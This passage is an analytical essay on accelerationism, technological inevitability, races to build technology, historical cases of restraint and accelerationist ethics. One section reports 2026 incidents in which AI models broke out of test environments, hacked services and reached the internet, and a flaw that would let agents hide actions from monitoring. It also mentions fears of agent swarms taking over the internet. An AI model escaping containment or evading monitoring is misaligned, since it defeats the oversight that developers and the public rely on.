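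The 17 per cent is an average over very different fields. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor with free access to the patents had almost nobody to sell to. Outside telecommunications, Bell did not control the customers, and newcomers could use its inventions to start businesses. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, thought the lawsuit had allowed the American semiconductor industry "to really get started".

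Research on employment protection is more divided. Aghion and colleagues cite work on American states which found that laws against unfair dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot easily dismiss them and keep the profits. They also cite a comparison which found that countries with less regulation had larger high-tech sectors. Similar rules can evidently have opposite effects, depending on whom they protect and what they make expensive.

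## Whether people can control technological change

Accelerationists often doubt that governments can regulate technology, which debates about regulation's effect on innovation take for granted. The founders of e/acc said that the force of technology and markets "cannot be stopped", and Land thinks society can no longer decide anything in time. Both positions come close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it.

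### Arrival, pace and form

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will arrive sooner or later, that it will arrive at a certain time whatever anyone does, or that its form and uses are settled too. Nuclear power fits the first claim better than the other two. After two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists in several countries soon saw that a chain reaction might be possible, so somebody would probably have built a reactor eventually. But the first one ran as early as 1942 because the American government wanted a bomb during a war. Most nuclear power stations today cool their reactors with ordinary water, largely because the US Navy had chosen that design for its submarines. Britain and Canada built other kinds that also worked.

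The evidence that technological change is beyond people's control is strongest for the arrival of new inventions. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so we would almost certainly have telephones if Bell had never lived. But knowing how to make something does not determine how people use it. Potters in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, yet nobody there built carts, probably because they had no animals strong enough to pull them.

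Land, Verdon and Andreessen need different claims.

| | Arrival | Pace | Form and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Practically certain | Beyond anyone's control | Settled: an economy that no longer needs people |
| Verdon | Certain in the long run | Open, or his campaign is pointless | Settled in outline: more intelligence, using more energy |
| Andreessen | Need not be certain | Open | Open, but markets must choose well |

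Andreessen's argument depends the least on the claim that people cannot control technology. He says that slowing AI causes deaths, which assumes that someone can slow it. Verdon's position is in between. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* calls accurate control of a chaotic society "practically impossible", but predicts only that a free system will outperform a controlled one "on sufficiently long timescales". People could therefore still have considerable control in the meantime.

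Land's case depends on the claim that the time available for decisions is shrinking, although people assume it will stay the same. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and the industry changes completely every six months, the law will always arrive too late. This is a serious point, because control depends on how quickly people can act relative to the change. But people can also decide in advance. American stock exchanges, for example, automatically stop all trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall 7 per cent in a day. Land's conclusion therefore holds only if people fail to build such safeguards or the safeguards fail.

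### Why restraint loses

The best argument for inevitability needs neither thermodynamics nor a runaway intelligence. It goes like this.

1. A powerful technology gives its owner an advantage in trade or war.
2. Several rivals can build it, and none of them can stop the others.
3. Anyone who holds back therefore loses ground to those who do not.
4. Sooner or later, those who held back either join the race or cease to matter.

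Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. A higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 for each | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| A races | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A should therefore race in either case, and so should B. Both then get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how people can fail to control a technology even though they make every decision about it.

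The argument applies only to rivals who act separately. If an authority can detect racing and penalize it by 2, racing brings 2 or 0 and holding back brings 3 or 1, depending on what the other company does, so both companies hold back. The argument also assumes that the winner benefits. If the winner's machine would destroy everyone, including its maker, as Land more or less expects, the winner would gain nothing by racing.

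Rivals can also be wrong about each other. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany gave up trying to build one in time for the war. When this became clear in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Nearly everyone else stayed, so something other than the race with Germany was keeping the project going.

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for every method that people choose purely for its efficiency, from assembly lines to advertising. Once surgeons or generals can measure which method works best, he argued, they no longer really choose. They adopt the most efficient one, and anyone who refuses it loses to those who accept it. Ellul hated this, and he told his American readers that it would continue only if people failed to resist.

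The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a milder determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought technologies had to come in a certain order, since nobody could build a hydroelectric plant before mastering the skills of the steam age. But he limited the claim that machines shape society to a period when capitalism had set technical change free and the institutions to guide it were still rudimentary. On this view, better institutions could bring technology under control.

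In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the technical means they already have. For example, a city builds motorways because its residents have cars, and then puts its new suburbs where only cars can reach them. The residents could in principle have chosen otherwise at every stage, but each stage made changing course more expensive.

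### Collingridge's dilemma

The British writer David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

He gave the example of a British royal commission that examined the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century and thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Limiting the number of cars would have been easy at the time, but nobody could have foreseen the smog, the traffic jams or the millions of deaths on the roads. Today everyone knows about these problems, but many people cannot get to work without a car.

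Accelerationists can use half of Collingridge's dilemma to argue that early rules will probably forbid the wrong things, because people know so little about a technology at the start. But the other half implies that technologies become harder to control if people wait, and faster change makes both problems worse because a technology then spreads further before anyone has studied it. Collingridge advised favoring technologies and policies that people can easily reverse. For example, a hospital can drop a faulty scheduling program within a day only if it has kept staff who can draw up its rota by hand.

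Late control is also possible, just slow. Governments did get rid of leaded petrol, about a century after companies introduced it.

The dilemma has already shaped the debate about pausing AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that testing that year's models for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, but the industry is also far larger now and harder to slow.

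### Why hasten the inevitable?

Campaigning for the technocapital singularity seems pointless if it will come anyway. The German philosopher Rudolf Stammler put the same puzzle to Marxists in the 1890s. They had organised a party to bring about socialism, which they said was inevitable, but nobody would form a party to bring about a lunar eclipse. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that human effort helps cause revolutions but not eclipses, and that socialism was inevitable because enough people would inevitably work for it.

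Plekhanov's reply is consistent, but it makes the outcome depend on what people do. Anyone who accepts it therefore cannot tell opponents that resistance is pointless, because enough resistance would change the outcome. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, complains that when e/acc's supporters are asked why the universe's tendency should be good, they answer that resistance is pointless because nobody can win a fight against it. The commenter finds this defeatism strange in a movement that presents itself as brave.

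Land mostly avoids the puzzle because he gives no advice. He writes that when people finally say they have to do something about acceleration, accelerationism in its colder forms "tends to laugh".

Verdon cannot dismiss the question of control, because he wants people to build. He can answer that superintelligence is certain to arrive and only the pace is undecided. Many of his opponents agree. In Citation Needed, Molly White describes AI safety advocates who believe that superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that people should develop it slowly. This answer concedes that people control something important, the pace. They can slow AI down by withholding whatever speeds it up, such as money, talent or permission to build data centres. Verdon must then show that faster is better, and the certainty of arrival does not help him show it.

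People who can control the pace of technological change also have some control over its form, since they can speed up one technology more than another. For example, an engineered epidemic may never get far if cheap tests and vaccines for new viruses arrive before the tools to design such viruses, but it may kill millions if the same technologies arrive in the opposite order.

Hyperstition offers another way out of the puzzle, since announcing the singularity may help to produce it. The general mechanism is real. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1948 as the "self-fulfilling prophecy", and Moore's law is a good technological example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers began to plan around the forecast. A company that expected its competitors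 to keep up with the law had to keep up too, and a supplier could safely develop equipment for chips that did not yet exist.

Suppose a project succeeds if at least 60 of 100 investors join, and each will join only if she expects at least 59 others to do so. If they all expect success, they all join, and if they all expect failure, nobody does, so either expectation proves correct. Both outcomes are stable, and a persuasive prophecy of either could bring it about, so neither is inevitable. Someone who defends accelerationism as a hyperstition therefore gives up the claim that the future it predicts will come whatever people think.

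Opponents of accelerationism have noticed that predictions about technology can be self-fulfilling. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "false and self-fulfilling". He also calls humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable", so he too treats the arrival as certain and the outcome as open. But believing in a prediction doesn't always make it come true. Moore's law slowed in the 2010s as transistors approached the size of a few dozen atoms, although the whole industry wanted it to continue. Some predictions even lead people to prevent what was predicted, as when scientists warned that the ozone layer would disappear and governments acted in time.

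### Gene splicing and the ozone layer

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Until they knew more about the danger, they wanted nobody to give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or to put DNA from animal viruses into them. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments, which involved a virus that causes tumours in hamsters.

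As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The rules still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. Others required sealed laboratories, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when no harm had appeared.

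The moratorium held because it required little. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, their leaders knew each other, most depended on government grants, and they expected to resume work soon. Competition returned when there was money to be made. In 1978 several groups raced to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules obliged Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard to work with the human gene under maximum containment, so they flew to a military laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. A team working with the start-up Genentech made insulin first by building the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not restrict.

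The participants at Asilomar wanted to change how people did genetic engineering, and for several years they succeeded. A determinist can fairly say that the technology arrived anyway, but nobody at Asilomar had wanted to prevent it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a much stronger case, because it restrained a large industry for decades. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments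 soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped using about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls.

The treaty restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, so countries that stayed out lost customers. According to the competition argument, they should have captured the market. The lost trade is the penalty from the example of the two companies. Rich countries also paid for new equipment in poorer ones. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes.

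Scientists could also check compliance from far away, because the gases mix into the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

The Montreal Protocol was easier to accept because substitutes for the chemicals it phased out let people keep their refrigerators. Nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that would bring the same profits without the same risks. Still, the protocol is a counterexample to the view that competition makes every profitable technology unstoppable. It also suggests that a similar agreement on AI would need, above all, ways to detect and penalize cheating.

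### The AI pauses of 2026

The AI companies had neither in 2026, but some of them slowed down anyway. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training runs for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

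In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

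Outsiders could not fully check the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

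Neither pause is much evidence about whether technological change is inevitable. Stopping temporarily to fix a problem is different from giving up a technology, and OpenAI restarted when it was satisfied with its own repairs.

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no accident forced it. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety. In December 2026, it was too early to say whether Anthropic would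 maintain the delay under pressure from competitors.

Since September, Amodei had argued for slowing AI development, in an essay whose title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of leading AI companies. He wanted to slow down because AI was beginning to speed up AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, but he did not want to halt training.

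His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with nearly as much access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with China. Without the evaluators, no company could tell whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which blocks one way for companies to escape the prisoner's dilemma. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to allow limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

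On 30 November Amodei added a "speed limit". Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to develop more capable models. He wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days. If a company needs 120 days to produce each new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle only slightly, to 134 days. But if AI cut the work to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace, and however fast the work became, the company could not complete more than 26 cycles a year. The intervals between models therefore could not keep halving, as those between Land's thresholds do in "Meltdown". The limit works only if the company cannot get round it by using a slightly older model, and only if its rivals wait too.

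OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Brockman, supports limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with the ability to monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but scores are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text in the same way, and a low score does not show how much damage a model could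 do to a power grid.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." OpenAI also says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and it wants common standards so that a careful company does not fall behind. OpenAI was making the competition argument even though it had just acted against it by pausing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic evidently believed that they could hold back alone for some weeks but not for long.

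Amodei considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. How strong this reason is depends on how fast others would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. It argues that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down too. The United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. The estimate comes with many caveats, but it casts doubt on the premise that whoever slows down must fall behind.

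Anthropic's restraint may not make up for its part in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices oblige others to match them. He admits that a company can do this best when it is in the lead, and that staying there speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and its safety standard is still far too low.

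### Taking over the machines

Some accelerationists think people can both speed up technological change and control it. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they say, but always in the same direction, because it develops only what earns a profit. It gives people slightly better gadgets while leaving them working as long as before. In their view, real acceleration would open up directions that capitalism closes off, so they want the left to keep existing factories, networks and software and put them to other uses.

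The manifesto criticizes the left just as harshly. Williams and Srnicek dismiss local projects and consensus meetings as "folk politics", too small for problems like climate change. They want think tanks, more control of the media and a plan for the economy. As a precedent they cite Cybersyn, a computer project in Chile under President Salvador Allende. From 1971 the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed a system that collected daily figures from state-owned factories by telex. Managers were to solve their own problems, and a problem went up to the next level only if they failed to solve it in time. During a strike by truck owners in 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out whether such a system could run an economy well for long.

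Land also objects that the manifesto calls for "a new Leninism without the NEP". Lenin's New Economic Policy of 1921 let Soviet peasants and traders sell for profit again after state control had helped ruin the economy. Land argues that Williams and Srnicek want state control of the economy without the markets that rescued it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a central plan, but less so to Beer, who wanted to leave most decisions in the factories. By 2017 Land also thought that left accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism. He was partly right, since in *Inventing the Future* (2015) Srnicek and Williams largely dropped the word "accelerationism" and called for automation, a basic income and a shorter working week.

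The competition argument is a bigger problem for the manifesto than Land's definitions are. A country that used its machines to give everybody more free time would still have neighbours that used theirs for economic growth. It might do well, as rich countries with short working hours do now, but the manifesto does not explain how it would keep up if the neighbours turned their growth into military power.

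### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looked for a way to steer acceleration without a central plan. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), a reply to Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he denied that all technologies should be accelerated equally. He proposed d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

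Buterin's main criterion is whether a technology makes it easier to defend than to attack. He also prefers defences that don't require anyone in power to decide who the good people are. An air filter in a school passes this test because it removes viruses regardless of who released them, whereas mass surveillance may stop attackers but gives its operator power over everyone else. He looks for such technologies to protect against physical attacks and disasters, disease, hacking, and deception. He likes Community Notes as a defence against deception. This system on the social network X adds a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate the correction helpful.

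The competition argument has little force against d/acc. A country does not weaken itself against its rivals by developing better vaccines or more secure software, so it can start without a treaty. Buterin's idea resembles "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed about twenty years earlier, but Buterin puts more weight on avoiding concentrated power.

Buterin soon concluded that defence might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) he considered what to do if superintelligence came within a few years. He first suggested making the users, sellers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received fresh signatures every week from several international bodies.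 The signatures would cover all such chips at once, so nobody could use the system to shut down only one company. Like the rules for halting share trading, the system would be set up before it was needed, but it would give a few institutions the considerable power to stop all large AI chips.

In *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025), Buterin criticised the language of inevitability as one of the arguments so flexible that people can use them to justify whatever they already wanted to do. *Balance of power*, published the following month, connects d/acc with his worry about concentrated power. He argues that if technology lets many more people cause a catastrophe, governments will want to control everyone, and that good defences open to all would weaken the case for doing so.

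The hardest part of d/acc is telling defence from attack. Collingridge's dilemma applies here, because people must judge a technology before they have seen how others use it. Software that finds security flaws, for example, can serve both sides. In the autumn of 2026, while its agents were testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The Straits Times reports that programmers had corrected the underlying error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but released no new version until OpenAI reported the flaw. An attacker with an equally capable AI could have found the flaw first, and a faster AI would not have helped the defenders much if nobody had released the fix.

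## Whether accelerationism subordinates individual human lives

Buterin wants technology that protects people. Critics accuse other accelerationists of caring more about the growth of technology than about people, and of treating individual lives as a means to that growth.

Evidence for this charge is easy to find. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord follow a "will of the universe" that they say favours greater and smarter civilisations, whatever they are made of. They say nothing about people who lose out along the way. Land expected nothing human to survive the near future. According to the New Yorker's article on his visit to San Francisco, reposted by Kritik Bakış, the CCRU called humanity "monkey-flake".

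Mike Brock, a former executive at the technology company Block, argues that e/acc makes technology an end in itself and subordinates human dignity to it. He thinks talk of inevitability makes this worse because it implies that people have no say. His essay, *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, appeared in Techdirt in May 2025 after first running on his own site, Notes From the Circus.

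Brock does not define dignity, but Immanuel Kant's 1785 distinction between price and dignity suits his argument. Kant wrote that something has a price if something else of equal worth can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. Parents who lose a child cannot replace that child by having another, as they could replace a broken kettle. Verdon and bayeslord write about intelligence as if it had only a price, because they would accept any material that carries it equally well.

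Brock also calls e/acc fascist, which is much less convincing, though a movement can undervalue individuals without being fascist. Fascists wanted an all-powerful state, whereas Verdon and bayeslord want central authorities to do as little as possible. Brock's main evidence is Andreessen's manifesto, but one of the passages he quotes from it praises "free people making free choices".

### From what nature favours to what people should do

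The moral argument in the *Notes* is short.

1. The universe favours futures in which greater and smarter civilisations capture more energy.
2. People should help to bring about what the universe favours.
3. People should therefore accelerate the growth of technology and intelligence.

Verdon and bayeslord argue at length for the first claim and hardly at all for the second. Even if the physics were sound, the conclusion would not follow from it alone. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moralists moved from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, the fact that a pill will bring down a fever does not show that a patient ought to take it unless she has some reason to want the fever down.

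A reader of the *Notes* made the same point in a comment about an imaginary doctor. The doctor declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills that the cancer consume her and that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body feed younger living things. His explanation of the soil chemistry may be entirely true, but it gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

An accelerationist could argue that "good" simply means whatever evolution favours. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this idea in *Principia Ethica* (1903), with Herbert Spencer as one of his targets. Moore noted that we can always sensibly ask whether a more evolved thing is also a better one. If the two words meant the same, the question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. A well-known objection is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and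 it was. Moore's argument therefore shows at most that the words differ in meaning. But chemists had evidence that water was H₂O, and nobody has comparable evidence that goodness is the capture of energy.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, a fierce public defender of Darwin, made a better objection in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). He pointed out that which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He added that thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do. He concluded that a society makes ethical progress by "combating" the process that produced it, for example by looking after people whom natural selection would have killed.

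Huxley accepted the reply that human beings are part of nature, so when they combat it, nature is only combating itself. This does not help Verdon, because regulators and safety campaigners are also part of nature. If the will of the universe includes everything people do, it gives them no reason to do one thing instead of another.

Elsewhere in the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord are more careful. They write that staying attached to the human form is counter-productive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", and that life will need energy from beyond the solar system to last. Hume would not have objected to either claim, since both say how to reach a goal, and many people share the goal of making life last. But a woman who mainly wants her grandchildren to have good lives has reason to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe only where it helps them.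 Verdon and bayeslord would have to persuade her that intelligence is worth having for its own sake.

### Two civilisations

Suppose two civilisations each capture all the light of their star. One consists of billions of beings who quarrel, fall in love and are mostly glad to be alive. The other consists of equally intelligent machines that mine asteroids, repair each other and build more light collectors, but experience nothing. Both are Type II on the Kardashev scale, which measures energy use, so the machines would score slightly higher if they captured 1 per cent more light.

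Nearly everyone would prefer the first civilisation to exist, and many would say the second is worthless. If they are right, energy and intelligence are valuable because of what they do for someone.

Verdon could agree, since he and bayeslord want civilisations to turn energy into "utility", and he could say the second civilisation has none. This would be a sensible position, but it would change the aim of acceleration. A civilisation that grew slowly and treated its members well might then be better than one that grew fast, and nobody could tell which was better by measuring energy use.

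The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, distinguishes between terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, and final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. Someone who fears only final extinction can be content for machines to replace every human. In a December 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres argued that effective accelerationists have more in common with many of the people who warn about AI than either side admits. Both groups hope that posthuman beings will spread through space, and they disagree mostly about how carefully to create them.

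This is unfair to those who warn about AI only because they do not want it to kill anybody. The *Notes* call for nobody's death and leave room for humans to live alongside machines, so it is also too strong to say that Verdon wants people to disappear. But if he does not care whether humans or machines carry intelligence forward, he has no reason to take special care that humans survive.

### Would the machines be conscious?

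Verdon and bayeslord do not consider the second civilisation a serious danger, because they expect conscious machines to outcompete "zombies", their word for highly intelligent machines without consciousness. If they are wrong, people might hand the future to machines that cannot enjoy it.

They also hold that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. This does not fit well with their other reason not to worry, that conscious machines will outcompete zombies. If every sufficiently intelligent machine is conscious, there will be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete.

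In philosophy, a zombie is usually an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. David Chalmers made the idea famous in the 1990s. Because the copy would behave exactly like the original, competition could never favour one over the other. Verdon and bayeslord must therefore mean machines that are built differently from conscious ones. They would lose to conscious machines only if consciousness did something useful that they could not do as efficiently without it.

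Some evidence suggests that consciousness is useful in human brains. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of view. When a researcher asks them to guess where an object in that area is, or which way it is moving, they often do much better than chance. But they rarely use this information unless prompted, and their guesses are cruder than ordinary sight. This fits the view that conscious vision helps with tasks that unconscious vision does badly.

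It does not show that machines would need consciousness for the same job. Birds fly by flapping their wings, but airliners carry far more without flapping. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and hardly anyone thinks the programs enjoyed winning.

Scientific theories of consciousness have opposite implications for whether highly intelligent machines would be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a brain is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many specialised processes at once, so that it can be remembered, talked about and acted on. If high intelligence requires this kind of sharing, highly intelligent machines would be conscious, and Verdon would be roughly right. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, whatever program it runs. Its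 supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. In that case, the most capable machines could all be zombies without being any less capable. No experiment has yet settled which theory is right, if either is.

Even if lacking consciousness is a real disadvantage for machines, it might take a long time to matter. Unconscious machines could displace humanity within decades, and the conscious machines that were supposed to outcompete them might then never be built, because nobody who cared about consciousness would be left to build them.

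Success in competition does not make conscious beings happy either. Chickens are extremely successful by number, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, far more than any other bird. But farmers have bred most meat chickens to grow so fast that many have trouble walking, so it would be hard to argue that chickens have benefited from their success.

### Is it parochial to care about humans?

Verdon and bayeslord are partly right to compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter as much as ours, even if it were made of silicon.

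But it doesn't follow that machines may replace us. A child in another country matters as much as a neighbour's child, but that doesn't permit anyone to exchange one for the other. The comparison with astronomy also fails, because people who thought the sun went round the Earth were wrong about a fact, while someone can love her family without believing anything false about their place in the universe.

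The *Notes* also argue from evolution. Verdon and bayeslord write that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared the species that branched off from it. This is true, but it gives an ancestor no reason to welcome a successor that would wipe it out. The Neanderthals' extinction may have helped make room for us, but we can be glad to exist without thinking that they should have welcomed it.

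Land does not defend himself against the charge of antihumanism. In QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), a copy of an essay written for Aeon, the philosopher Vincent Lê argues that Land's politics changed but his motive was always to attack human narcissism. In Lê's account, Land thinks people behave as if reality revolved around them, although they will all die and none of their values will survive. Around 1988, Land thought a revolt against capitalism was the best cure for this illusion. By 1993 he thought capitalism's own machines would be a better cure, because a superintelligence would show people how limited their minds are.

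When Grimes questioned Land in San Francisco, she told him she felt "an incredible urge to make it stop and see beauty more". The New Yorker summarises part of his reply as saying that history has a destination, but not one for humans.

Land is right that the universe takes no interest in us, but this has no bearing on how much people should matter to each other. A man who learns that the sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable still has every reason to feed his daughter. The universe takes no interest in capital or superintelligence either, so Land cannot use its indifference to justify preferring them. When he predicts that AI will change Grimes's mind about what is beautiful, he relies on a standard of beauty, which is a value like any other.

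### Gains to the whole and losses to its members

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls made an objection to utilitarianism that applies with even greater force to e/acc. Utilitarians want to produce the greatest total happiness. Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because he thought it wrongly treats a society as if it were one large person. If a woman has a painful tooth out today, she herself will be free of toothache next week, which makes up for the pain. But if one person suffers so that another can benefit, the second person's gain doesn't make up for the first person's suffering.

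Utilitarians at least count everyone's happiness. Verdon and bayeslord describe civilisation as an organism made up of organisms and ask what makes it grow. But as Spencer saw, a society has no consciousness of its own, so when some of its members lose by its growth, only other people can enjoy the gain.

The hand-loom weavers in Marx's speech lost most of their wages while millions of people got cheaper cloth. The buyers may well have gained more than the weavers lost, but their savings did not go to the weavers. Some economists call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Rawls's objection explains why it matters whether they do. An accelerationist could meet much of the objection by ensuring that the losers are compensated, for instance from a tax on the firms that gain from automation. This would take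 a government strong enough to collect the tax, which Verdon and bayeslord might find hard to accept.

Molly White argues in Citation Needed that talk of an AI that will either destroy humanity or cure every disease distracts from people who are losing out now. She points to bias in existing software, the erosion of artists' rights, and "ghost labor", the poorly paid and mostly invisible human work behind AI products. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its software to recognise them. Some said the work had left them traumatised. ChatGPT's usefulness to other people does not compensate these workers.

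White adds that the distraction is very convenient for companies that profit from AI. She may be right, but a convenient belief can still be true, and a person can worry about both underpaid workers and future catastrophes. Accelerationists can also fairly argue that AI companies could pay these workers properly without slowing down much.

Silicon Florist's *a16z releases techno optimist manifesto* (2023) quotes a passage in which Andreessen accepts that machines take some choices away from people, but says that the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for this. That may be true for someone who enjoys the abundance, but a warehouse worker whose movements are timed by software may lose a good deal of freedom so that a customer can get a parcel a day earlier.

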